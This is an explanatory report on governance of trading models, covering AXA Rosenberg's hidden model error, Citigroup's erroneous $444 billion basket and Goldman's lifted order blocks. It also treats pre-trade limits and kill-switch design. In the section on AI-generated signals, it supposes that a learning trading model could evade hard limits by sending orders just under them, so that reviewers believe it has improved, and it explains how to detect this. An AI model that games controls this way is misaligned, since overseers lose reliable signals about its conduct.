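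Parmar (2023) reported in *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything* that Two Sigma's equivalent of a board was a management committee whose only members were the founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. In its March 2023 filing, reproduced in Business Insider's *A war between 2 billionaire hedge-fund founders spilled out into the open* (2023), the firm admitted that the committee could not agree on "corporate governance and oversight matters". It warned that the disagreements could keep employees from fully carrying out important research and engineering work.

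The feud between Overdeck and Siegel may explain why the delay in fixing the open database lasted so long, but it is a poor explanation of how the delay started. Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that Overdeck ran the modelers, Siegel ran the engineers, and the two had to agree on most decisions. A dispute about how modelers may use a system that engineers maintain would involve both men. But the article does not connect the feud with the database, and it dates the worst of the quarrel to the pandemic and after, when the weakness was already at least a year old.

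### Why the news stopped

In neither case did the person who found the fault hide it, although people have an obvious reason to play down faults in their own models. At AXA Rosenberg, the person who found the error wanted it corrected at once and reported it to Rosenberg, who had the most to lose. Rosenberg had written the original model, owned or controlled 21% of the group and received a share of its fee income. He also sat on a special board that broke deadlocks on the main board.

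Only Rosenberg and a small informal group had full access to the code, and nobody in that group had compliance duties. The SEC's enforcement director said at the time that such firms often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff (CIO, *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch*). The SEC did not establish Rosenberg's motive, but a firm can reasonably assume that a model's creator should not decide who is told about its faults.

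Doubt about whether the error mattered made it easier to stay silent. Clients' returns were poor, but many quantitative funds had done badly since 2007, so market conditions were a believable explanation. (A later section covers statistical methods for telling bad luck from a broken model.) The research centre made only rudimentary estimates of the error's effect, and Rosenberg ordered no meaningful analysis. His answer to the board therefore depended on the word "significant", which no director could challenge without a figure for the error's effect.

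A firm that waits for a reliable estimate of an error's effect before it tells the board could wait more than a year. Axa Rosenberg first expected to give clients its analysis in July 2010, but in August it was promising results by early September. Vanguard had by then concluded that the error affected two of its three funds, but still did not know by how much (InvestmentNews, *Vanguard, Principal latest to ax Axa Rosenberg*).

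At Two Sigma, open access had caused no losses before somebody misused the database, so engineers who wanted to restrict access could point only to a possible future loss.

Fear of client withdrawals is the hardest cause to prove, since it does not appear as a motive in either AXA Rosenberg order. Such a fear would have been justified. Within weeks of the disclosure, pension funds in Los Angeles, Ohio, Florida and Fresno had dismissed the firm, according to Berman Tabacco's *AXA Rosenberg Case Rattles Investors* (2010). Vanguard and Principal later did the same. The firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011.

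Some clients would probably have left AXA Rosenberg over the error alone, and others over its poor returns, but the concealment must have driven some away too. Principal's director of investment services cited "qualitative events" over the preceding months, a phrase that fits concealment better than a missing conversion step. Two Sigma's assets, by contrast, grew from about $60 billion in 2023 to $85 billion in 2026 despite the tampering, although some clients left during the founders' feud. Two Sigma also had strong returns, so its growth does not show that AXA Rosenberg could have kept its clients by being candid.

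Staff may fail to report a fault even when a written rule requires them to. AXA Rosenberg's escalation policy required staff to tell the global chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about a breakdown in risk controls that caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. The eventual loss was about 2,000 times the higher figure. The policy also covered anything that might damage the firm's reputation, so the research centre's staff had to report the error even if they did not know what it had cost.

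The policy had no way to ensure that staff would report a fault when a powerful person forbade it. Dollar thresholds also invite arguments about whether a fault is large enough to report, and people who want to delay the report can do so by not calculating the amount. At Two Sigma, a threshold based on actual losses would have been useless for the first 32 months after staff recognized the weakness, because the alleged tampering had not yet begun.

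### Which remedies would have worked

If the deadline for reporting a fault starts when someone suspects it, staff don't have to settle how large the fault is before they report it. AXA Rosenberg's policy could have required anyone who suspected a fault in a live model to tell the risk function within two working days. Rosenberg broke the existing policy and might well have broken this one. But the employee who discovered the fault asked Rosenberg whether the chief investment officer should know, and a personal duty to report would have given him no reason to ask. He might still have obeyed Rosenberg, who was his chairman, but each of his colleagues would have had the same duty, and one of them did eventually go to the chief executive.

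This deadline would have done little for Two Sigma, where staff had already reported the weakness and the firm instead needed a deadline for deciding how to fix it. For example, if engineers and modelers could not agree on a permanent solution within a month, the head of risk could have made the database read-only for most users until they did. This would have been somewhat less convenient for modelers, but it would have made the alleged tampering much harder.

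The next remedy is to have the risk function report directly to a committee of the board. The way AXA Rosenberg's secret came out provides some evidence for this. The London team had been testing the model because clients complained about their exposure to particular industries, and it reported to the global chief investment officer, not to Rosenberg. By August 2009 the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research centre's employees admitted that it existed. With access to independent directors, the team could have told them before the October meeting. The committee would have had to exclude Rosenberg, who was the chairman, or the team would have been reporting to him.

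A direct line at Two Sigma would have led to the same two founders. Both gave their committee seats to delegates in 2024, but the dispute has continued. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma’s Feuding Founders Head to Arbitration in Fresh Battle* reported that, as of August 2026, the founders' representatives were in arbitration over who was co-chief executive. A firm run this way needs an outside director with a deciding vote, or a head of risk who can restrict a system without the founders' consent.

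Protecting people who report faults would probably have helped most at AXA Rosenberg. Several employees knew of the error and at least one senior executive argued for telling the chief executive, but nobody told him for five months. The SEC (2012) later took no action against that senior executive, mainly because he cooperated early with its investigation and partly because he had given this advice. The prospect of such leniency is a weak incentive to defy the chairman.

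The SEC also made the firm set up an anonymous reporting system, but reports go to a committee of senior executives, including some from the research centre. Rosenberg could also easily have guessed who had spoken, because only a handful of people had attended the meetings in June 2009. A rule that protects reporters by name, with a director checking their pay and promotion for the next two years, would be more useful to such a small group.

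Staff at Two Sigma reported the database problem under their own names, so protecting people who report faults would not have got it fixed. But the SEC also found that the firm had broken the SEC's whistleblower rule by requiring departing employees to declare that they had made no complaint to any government agency. Employees who expect to sign such a declaration have a reason not to go to a regulator when the firm ignores them.

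An independent estimate of the fault's size would have changed the October board meeting. AXA Rosenberg eventually hired Cornerstone Research, an economics consultancy, which estimated each portfolio's extra exposure to common factors month by month. It combined that exposure with the factors' returns to find the gain or loss, then assumed the client would have kept the difference invested. If the error led a $500 million portfolio to hold 4 percentage points too much in oil companies, and their shares did 10% worse than the rest in one month, the portfolio would have lost 0.4%, or $2 million.

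A full calculation for 1,421 portfolios is slow, but staff outside the research centre could have worked through ten of the largest in a few weeks. That would have shown directors whether the fault involved thousands of dollars or many millions.

Two Sigma would have had to estimate losses that had not yet happened. Analysts could have changed the parameters of a few models in a copy of the system and measured how far the resulting trades differed from the intended ones. The estimate would have been rough, since nobody could know which models an intruder would choose, but it would have given the engineers a dollar figure to weigh against the inconvenience of restricted access.

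### How many suspicions should reach the board

One objection is that staff at trading firms suspect faults every day, and most of these suspicions come to nothing. Directors who receive all of them will stop reading, much as Knight Capital's staff left automated warning emails unread in 2012. AXA Rosenberg's thresholds illustrate the difficulty. The firm managed $70 billion, so errors worth $25,000 must have been common, and a policy that treats so many errors as urgent is easy to ignore.

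The objection applies to the board but not to the risk function. Staff can report every suspicion to risk staff, who can dismiss most of them quickly, and the directors need to see only what remains. The SEC's settlement with AXA Rosenberg similarly required the chief compliance officer to tell the chief executive and the board about material breaches immediately and about other breaches at least once a quarter.

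For suspected model faults, a firm could send a case to the board's risk committee when any of these is true:

- the fault could cost more than an agreed amount and is still unrepaired after 30 days;
- the model's owner and the risk function disagree about whether it matters;
- somebody has told staff not to discuss it.

Suppose staff report 200 suspicions a year and the risk function settles 190 of them within a month. The committee would receive the other ten or so, in addition to the routine board reports described earlier. AXA Rosenberg's error would have qualified for referral to the committee at once, because of the instruction to keep quiet. Two Sigma's would have qualified by April 2019, 31 months before the first alleged change.

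Reporting a suspicion should not automatically stop the model. If it did, staff would hesitate to report faults they were unsure of, and traders would pressure those who reported them. The risk function can investigate while trading continues, perhaps with smaller positions, and call for a halt if the evidence grows.

This arrangement lets the risk function suppress a case by dismissing it. Internal audit can guard against that by re-examining a random sample of dismissed cases each year, including some about the models that earn the most money.

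## Setting limits that stop orders automatically

A firm may need weeks to find out whether a suspected fault is real. A pre-trade control is much faster because nobody has to diagnose the fault first. It compares one feature of the order, such as its price or size, with a preset limit. An order can still do great harm if that limit is wrong, or if no control checks the feature that makes the order dangerous.

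### The five required controls

In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of RTS 6 lists the controls that every algorithmic trading firm must have, but each firm sets its own numerical limits.

| Control | What it reads | What it compares this with | What it blocks | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price | A reference price for that share or contract, plus or minus a margin | Orders priced too far from the market | Far too many shares at a sensible price |
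| Maximum order value | Price times quantity | A limit in money | Orders worth too much | Thousands of small orders that add up |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or contracts | A limit in shares or contracts | Orders for too many of them | A modest number of very expensive shares |
| Message limit | The count of new orders, changes and cancellations | A maximum count, usually per second | Messages above the maximum | A single enormous order |
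| Limit on repeated execution | How many times a strategy has run | A preset number of runs | All further trading by the system, until a designated person switches it back on | A mistake in the first run |

Limits on value and volume each catch errors that the other misses. Suppose an algorithm tries to sell 1 million shares worth £10 each, but a faulty data feed gives the price as 10 pence. The calculated value is only £100,000, so the order passes a £1 million value limit, but a limit of 200,000 shares stops it. An order for 10,000 shares passes that volume limit, but could be worth £20,000 or £20 million depending on the company, and the value limit stops it if it is worth £20 million.

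A price collar must limit the total price move over a period as well as how far each order is from the latest price. If an algorithm sells so heavily that each batch of orders pushes the price down by 1%, every new order is still close to the latest price, so a collar that allows 2% either side of that price blocks nothing. After 20 batches the price has fallen by 18% (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A collar that allows 5% either side of the starting price would stop the selling after the sixth batch.

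Cancellations count towards the message limit, so a firm must make sure the limit cannot delay the mass cancellation its kill switch sends.

ESMA expects firms to apply the controls to every order, including a market maker's quotes. A firm may omit a control only if it is irrelevant to the firm's trading or another control serves the same purpose, and it must explain the omission in its yearly self-assessment. Exchanges run similar checks. For example, Wiener Börse's *pre trade controls* describes a maximum volume that the Vienna exchange sets for each instrument. ESMA says firms should not rely only on such checks. An exchange does not know how much a trader meant to sell or how much the firm can afford to lose.

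### The whole order and its pieces

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones, so a limit on each small order does not cap the total. Suppose a client wants to sell $50,000 of shares and a trader enters $500 million. The algorithm splits this into 5,000 orders of $100,000 each. Each is below a limit of $1 million per order, so the firm sells the full $500 million without triggering the control. A $50 million limit on the whole order would have stopped it before the algorithm split it.

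ESMA expects limits on both the original (parent) order and the smaller (child) orders it is split into. It also expects a running total of what the algorithm has sent, in case the software gets stuck in a loop. For example, a $40 million parent order passes a $50 million limit and should be split into 400 child orders of $100,000. If a bug makes the algorithm start again after the last one, the check on the running total blocks the 401st. The check on the parent order can't catch this error, because the parent order was correct.

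Traders often buy or sell a basket, which is a group of orders in different shares that they send together. If each order has a generous limit, a basket of several hundred orders can also be almost any size.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who may change them

ESMA says that firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. The trading desk must not be able to override a hard block, even with somebody else's consent. Traders also may not get round one by splitting a blocked order into smaller orders. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds, so that a trader gets a warning before an order comes near the hard limit.

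A limit sometimes blocks a genuine order, such as a pension fund's order to sell $80 million of shares through a broker whose limit is $50 million. Article 15 lets the broker send the order if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The exception must be temporary, apply only to that trade and arise only in exceptional circumstances. If a desk needs an exception every week, its limit is wrong for its business and should be reviewed.

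Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, with help from IT. Traders know how large normal orders are, risk staff know how much the firm is willing to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. Any change to a hard block should involve risk and compliance staff. A firm may let traders choose their own soft blocks if it trains them to do so.

A written approval rule achieves little if the software lets traders change a limit without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup's London broker changed the maximum value in a system that quotes prices for equity derivatives about 985 times, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A risk committee should have approved each change, but the traders did not know this. Only 31 changes raised the limit, so many of the others may have been harmless or even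 cautious. Elsewhere at the firm, a limit change requested in a quarterly review had still not been made in the system six months later.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client asked the same Citigroup firm to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

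The trader meant to sell a basket worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million, which looked right for the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

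At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard-block messages among them; the rest were soft. One soft block, for baskets above $100 million, should have displayed the basket's total value. Because of the missing data, it showed only a message that the system could not find the value. This warning was at the bottom of the list. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

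| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | | $58 million |
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system received | 291 | $196 billion |
| It rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The VWAP algorithm started to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
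| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The market bought before cancellation | | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its orders over the whole day, which probably limited the damage more than any warning did. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader saw a large and growing short position on the desk's risk screen instead of the expected long one, and found the mistake. Staff assigned to monitor the trading had not raised the alarm. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

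The controls stopped more than 90% of the erroneous basket, yet the firm still sold about 24 times what the trader had intended. The main reason was that the firm had no hard limit in London on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The London system did limit each order to $2 billion, but this was far too high to be useful. The average order in the erroneous basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so it passed.

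Two other limits could have helped. A hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume applied to orders that went straight to an exchange, but not to those that went through the algorithm. The FCA found that the block would have stopped the entire basket if it had covered those orders too. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

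Within 11 days Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit per order to $250 million, extended the volume block to algorithmic orders and restored the 5% threshold. These limits would stop another $444 billion basket, but not necessarily a trader who added one zero to $58 million, because $580 million is well below $4 billion and could be spread thinly over hundreds of shares. To catch smaller errors like that, the firm still depends mainly on traders reading soft warnings.

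In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both amounts are after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case covered four years of weak controls as well as the events of that morning. The PRA considered the failures worse because supervisors and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly pointed out weaknesses.

### The blocks that Goldman Sachs staff lifted

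At Goldman Sachs in August 2013, an automatic control detected a problem and stopped the orders, but an employee allowed them to resume. The bank's system tried to match clients' options orders with the bank's own indications of interest. These were provisional offers to trade that were supposed to stay inside the bank until a client's order matched them. The SEC (2015) found that on 20 August, after a software change, a configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1 each. In less than an hour before the market opened, Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges.

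The bank set its price checks much wider before the market opened than during normal hours. There is some reason to do this, since prices are less reliable before trading starts, but the SEC found the margins unreasonably wide and said that checks similar to the daytime ones would have caught thousands of the orders. The $1 price mattered because an option contract usually covers 100 shares. If the option is worth $5 a share, a bank that sells a contract at $1 a share loses $400.

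Goldman also had message limits, which it called circuit breakers, that blocked outgoing options orders when the rate of messages became too high. They blocked orders that morning, but an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored trading systems, repeatedly lifted the blocks before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. Stempel reported that the employee believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. The bank had not given its policy on lifting blocks to everyone who needed it, and some of those responsible did not fully understand it.

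Nobody had told Mission Control about the new system either, which the bank had switched on the day before, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). This probably affected how the employee understood the blocks. Without knowing that new software had just gone live, someone could plausibly attribute a jump in the message rate to a busy morning instead of suspecting the software.

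Within minutes of the opening, other traders had bought or sold about 1.5 million contracts against the erroneous orders. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, which reduced the loss to $38 million. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Goldman's message limits would not count as hard blocks under ESMA's definition, because one employee could lift them alone. That definition came 13 years later and does not apply in the US. Article 15 has a similar weakness, because it requires a designated person to switch a system back on after too many repeated runs but does not say what that person must check first. A firm could require that person to find out why the limit tripped and get the algorithm owner's agreement.

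The SEC found another weakness that played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated only every 30 minutes how much of its capital limit it had used, and it had no automatic way to stop orders once it exceeded the limit. A system that trades $60 million a minute can trade $1.8 billion between calculations.

### Choosing the numbers

Tightening a limit catches more mistakes but also stops more genuine trades. ESMA does not suggest specific values, but it expects firms to write down how they set their limits, to use data, and to consider what they trade, where they trade it, and how easily the market absorbs their orders.

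Suppose a desk sends 10,000 genuine orders a month. Of these, 1,000 are worth more than $1 million, ten are over $5 million and the largest is $20 million. Traders also make two mistakes a month, one worth $2 million and the other $30 million. A soft block at $1 million catches both mistakes but produces 1,002 warnings, so only one warning in 501 is about a mistake. A soft block at $5 million produces 11 warnings, including one about the $30 million mistake, but misses the $2 million one. A hard block at $25 million stops the $30 million mistake and no genuine orders. At $5 million it would also stop ten genuine orders, and at $2 billion it would stop nothing.

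On these figures, the desk might choose a hard block at $25 million and a soft block at $5 million. It would accept an occasional $2 million mistake to keep warnings rare enough that people read them. A different desk might find $2 million too much to risk. The data can show how many false alarms each limit produces, but someone has to decide how many mistakes the firm will tolerate.

A single dollar limit rarely suits every share. A $5 million order is small for a stock that trades $2 billion a day, but it is most of a day's trading in one that trades $6 million. Limits based on average daily volume account for this difference. Citigroup's London system warned traders when an order reached 30% of a day's volume.

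Limits also go out of date. Citigroup had a sensible reason to widen its price limit in March 2020, but no plan to narrow it again. A temporary limit could expire automatically, for example after two weeks, unless the risk function renews it. The FCA found that most of the ten trading firms it reviewed in 2025 adjusted their controls to the type of algorithm and asset. Many also ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit. A bank with many desks and older systems may have more trouble keeping its limits consistent, as Citigroup did between London and New York.

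### How warnings become a habit

A trader who sees 50 false warnings a day learns to click past them. There were signs of this at Citigroup well before 2022. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning and sent a basket of orders to the algorithm. The warning was valid, because a software update had wrongly attached price limits to the orders. The loss was small. According to the PRA, the trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in that system were appropriate.

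The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings in May 2022 was at fault, but the pop-up was also poorly designed. It mixed hard and soft blocks in one list, let the trader dismiss all the soft ones with a single click, and gave no prominence to the one warning about the size of the whole basket. ESMA recommends requiring traders to do something deliberate to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. If the system had asked the trader to type the intended dollar value and compared it with the basket's true value, it would have detected the mismatch between $58 million and $444 billion.

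Retyping may lose its effect if traders have to do it 50 times a day, and ESMA cites no trial of how well it works. Firms should probably reserve it for the largest orders and use fewer warnings overall.

### What trigger and override counts reveal

ESMA wants firms to count how often their limits are triggered and use the counts when reviewing those limits, but the override rate alone can mislead. In the example above, with the soft block at $1 million, a perfectly careful trader would override 1,000 of the 1,002 warnings, or 99.8%. A careless trader would override all 1,002, which is almost the same rate. The firm also needs to know how long traders take to respond to warnings and how many orders they correct.

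The table shows invented figures for one month at three desks of similar size.

| Measure | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-block warnings | 1,000 | 0 | 12 |
| Warnings that traders overrode | 998 | 0 | 9 |
| Typical time before an override | 2 seconds | | 40 seconds |
| Orders that traders corrected or withdrew after a warning | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard blocks | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard-blocked orders that proved genuine | 39 | | 0 |
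| Largest order sent, as a share of the hard limit | 100% | 3% | 70% |

Desk A's limits are too tight. Nearly every order they stop is genuine, and nobody can properly check an order in two seconds. Desk B's limits are probably too loose, since its largest order was only 3% of the hard limit and a mistake 30 times that size would pass. At desk C, traders take time over the warnings and change a quarter of the orders, which suggests the limits are about right. One month is short for events this rare, so the firm should look at a year of data before it changes desk C's limits.

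Desk B's zeros could also mean that its controls are switched off. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff disabled some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug disabled three further controls at the same time, including one that blocked duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single share, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before the firm did, because a disabled control raises no alerts. A firm can tell a loose limit from a disabled control by regularly using a test environment to send an order that the control should block, and confirming that it does.

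### When AI produces the signals

Pre-trade controls do the same job when a trading system uses AI, because the limits that FMSB describes operate outside the AI. But AI makes those limits harder to set, because past orders are a less reliable guide to future ones.

If a conventional algorithm buys either 1,000 or 5,000 shares when a signal appears, its largest possible order is obvious from the code. Another algorithm might buy 10,000 shares for each point of a score produced by a machine-learning model. If the score has peaked at 0.8 in a year of trading, the largest order so far was for 8,000 shares. But if a strange input or a retraining produces a score of 40, the algorithm will try to buy 400,000. A firm that relied on its trading history might have thought a limit of 500,000 shares was generous but safe, and that limit would not stop the order.

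ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of signals that their systems can act on, including those from models that may produce different outputs from the same input. Staff could feed the model extreme and corrupted data, record the largest orders that result, and repeat this after each retraining. They could also cap the model's score, say at 1, before it reaches the algorithm. The cap is more dependable because tests cannot cover every input to a complex model.

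ESMA also considers it good practice to measure the effect of the firm's own orders during the day and update the limits accordingly. This is useful if the limits tighten when the market becomes fragile. But limits that widen automatically in volatile markets could make the volatility worse if the firm's own algorithm is causing it. A fixed outer limit that no program can change would prevent this.

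A model that learns from its results could also learn to avoid blocks, as a trader might. If large orders keep failing and smaller ones succeed, reinforcement learning may favour a stream of orders just below the limit. The number of hard blocks would then fall, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model had improved. The reviewer could detect the avoidance by checking order sizes, because an unusual number would be at 95% to 100% of the maximum. A limit on the running total would still stop the stream.

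## Building and testing the emergency stop

Pre-trade controls cannot recall an order that has already passed them. By the time somebody notices a fault, an algorithm may have thousands of orders waiting at several exchanges, and the firm needs a kill switch to cancel them. Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their waiting orders at once in an emergency, at any or all venues. These orders include those from individual traders, desks and clients.

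The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Suppose a broker has 6,000 orders waiting and a faulty algorithm sent 150 of them. If the orders are reliably labelled, staff can cancel just those 150. Otherwise, they must search for them while the fault continues or cancel all 6,000, including orders that clients still want and orders that reduce the firm's own risk.

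Article 12 deals only with cancellation. An algorithm that is still running may replace a cancelled order within milliseconds, so a switch that only cancels orders could leave the market much as it was. The PRA goes further and expects both manual and automated controls that stop trading or shut users out, and that require a person to restart trading. Even then, the venue may match an order while the request to cancel it is still on its way, so the firm's position can still change for a moment after somebody presses the switch.

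### From one order to the whole firm

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU regulator ESMA, does not require firms to connect all their systems to a single button. A firm may combine several switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. A bank with five order systems could therefore have five switches, but it would need someone ready to operate each one.

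Staff also need options narrower than a full shutdown, or they will hesitate to stop anything. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA describes responses ranging from stopping an algorithm in one share, market or client account to using the full kill switch.

| Scope of the halt | When it is useful | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One order | A client's order has the wrong quantity | The algorithm sends another like it |
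| One algorithm | Staff have traced the fault to it | Other algorithms use the same faulty data |
| One desk | Several algorithms misbehave, or nobody knows which one is at fault | Another desk relied on this one to offset its risk |
| One venue connection | The connection or the venue's data is faulty | The software sends the same orders to other venues |
| The whole firm | The cause is unknown and the harm is spreading | Healthy algorithms stop too, and leave positions unprotected |

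### Switches at the exchange

Exchanges offer their own kill switches, which can still work when a firm's systems have frozen. Cboe, which runs several American exchanges, describes one in *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*. Members of its futures exchange can use a web page to cancel a single order by its number, everything under a firm's identifier, or orders filtered by product, account or connection.

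Another tool cancels orders when a connection fails. Trading connections carry short "heartbeat" messages at regular intervals to show that they are working. On its share and options exchanges, Cboe (2026) lets members choose to have all their open orders cancelled if nothing arrives for two intervals. If the interval were one second, the orders would stay in the market for about two seconds after a cable broke. Without this setting, the orders stay in the market and can still trade, even though the firm's systems cannot reach them. The tool does not detect a runaway algorithm, because such an algorithm keeps sending messages.

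Some settings can weaken a halt. In share trading, Cboe normally lets cancellations through when a member exceeds its message limit, but the member can choose a pause instead. The exchange then stops reading messages above the limit, including cancellations, until a timer runs out. A member with several identifiers must change the settings for each one separately, even if they share a connection.

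An exchange's block on a firm's orders may end without anyone lifting it. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the futures exchange rejects new orders until somebody resets the switch or the system restarts for the next trading segment. If staff have not also stopped the algorithm inside the firm, it could start trading again while they are asleep.

The right people also need access to the switch. When Cboe let futures members operate its kill switch through their own software in 2021, each user needed a key from the exchange and a privilege from the firm's account administrator, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API* (2021). A firm that doesn't check these privileges in advance may discover during an emergency that one was never granted.

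### The position that a halt leaves behind

Suppose a desk trades on small price gaps between shares and futures on a share index. Its algorithm has bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell $50 million of futures, a position that would gain roughly what the shares lose if the market falls. Somebody presses the kill switch between the two steps. The firm has no orders in the market, but it owns $50 million of unhedged shares, and a 2% fall costs it $1 million. If the algorithm had sold the futures before the halt, the same fall would have cost the firm almost nothing.

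RTS 6 addresses this problem. Article 14 requires firms to have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. Article 17 requires them to be able to calculate their exposure in real time. The PRA adds that risk staff should plan for a failure that leaves the firm unable to meet its contracts, which could happen to a broker halfway through a client's order.

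The simplest design cancels all open orders and blocks new ones. It doesn't depend on software that may be broken, but staff must then sell the futures by hand through a separate system. If that takes 15 minutes and the market falls 2% in the meantime, the firm loses the full $1 million.

A more selective switch blocks only orders that would increase the firm's risk. The algorithm could still sell the $50 million of futures, which might remove the exposure within seconds. But the switch needs an accurate record of the firm's position. If the algorithm had already sold the futures but a fault kept the sales out of the firm's records, the switch would allow another $50 million sale, and the firm would lose money if the market rose. To guard against this, the switch can use a separate record of positions that staff or software constantly check against the venues' records.

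In a controlled wind-down, a simple program that is independent of the faulty algorithm reduces the position at a set pace. If it sells the futures evenly over 20 minutes while the market falls steadily by 2%, the loss is about $500,000, because on average only half the shares are unprotected. Selling all the futures at once would avoid most of that loss but might push their price down. If the quick sale lowered the average selling price by 0.2%, it would cost $100,000. A quick sale makes sense for futures on a major share index, where $50 million is a small amount, but the firm might need days to trade that much of a small company's shares.

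A firm could build all three and choose according to what it still trusts. It can allow risk-reducing orders if its position records match those of the venues. Otherwise, it should cancel all orders and have people work out the position before trading. Most firms can cancel orders at once and sell positions gradually, which reconciles the duty to cancel immediately with ESMA's request, in its 2017 answer, for gradual procedures that limit disorder. This is harder for a large market maker, because the sudden loss of its quotes can itself unsettle the market.

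### Who may press it

Article 12 does not specify who may use the kill switch. The PRA expects firms to have a governance process for the switch but lets them decide who may use it.

Traders are the obvious choice to trigger the emergency stop because they usually watch their algorithms most closely and know what normal trading looks like. But they may wait a few minutes in the hope that the problem goes away, and may not see that other desks have the same fault. Risk staff have less reason to wait and can see trading across the whole firm, and the PRA already expects them to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading. They may take longer to understand a problem, though, and the firm needs one of them on duty whenever it trades.

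Requiring two people to approve an emergency stop protects against accidents and against an employee who wants to cause harm, but it also makes delay more likely. Suppose a trader and a risk officer can each respond within a minute 90% of the time. The firm can then stop within a minute 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) if both must agree, and 99% of the time if either can act alone, provided the same event does not keep both away.

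Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that one named person should have that authority, because committees that share responsibility tend to stall when speed matters. They cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% of whom felt least prepared for either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators. The survey came from Wolters Kluwer, which employs both authors and sells compliance services to banks. The figure combines two problems, and the article is mainly about lending and debt collection, so it provides little evidence about trading desks. Duffus and May also argue, in a point that applies to any business, that a kill switch is of no practical use if managers won't switch the system off because nothing can replace it.

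If only one named person can halt trading, that person may be unavailable when a halt is needed. A better arrangement would let any trader stop his or her own algorithms, or the whole desk if the cause is unclear. The risk officer on duty could stop any trading, including the whole firm's, without asking permission. If the risk officer did not answer within a minute, the head of any trading desk could do the same. Only restarting trading should require two people to agree. To reduce accidental halts, the screen could show how many orders the halt will cancel and what position will remain, and then ask for one confirmation.

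An alert might go unanswered. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that covers this case for the company's most severe monitoring alerts. The company should pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A trading firm could copy this rule, but a one-minute deadline would be more suitable, because an algorithm that buys $3 million of shares a minute would buy $90 million in half an hour.

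### A drill worth running

RTS 6 requires an annual test of business continuity arrangements, which include the policy on using the kill switch. The annual stress test must also cover the switch, without affecting live trading. Firms must periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. ESMA suggests retesting the switch after any change to its logic.

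A firm could satisfy much of this with a scheduled test in which an engineer presses the button and checks that it cancels the orders, but that would not show whether anyone would press it in a real emergency. In a more useful drill, an organizer plants a fault in a copy of the trading system without warning the desk. The person who normally decides whether to halt trading is away, and the traders have to find out which algorithm is responsible. A day with few staff is a good choice, since Citigroup's erroneous basket went out on a public holiday.

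The invented board report described earlier gave a halt time of 9 minutes and 40 seconds. A full record of that drill might look like this:

| Time since the fault began | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 45 seconds | A trader recognizes the fault and phones for permission to stop |
| 9 minutes | Someone with authority answers and presses the switch |
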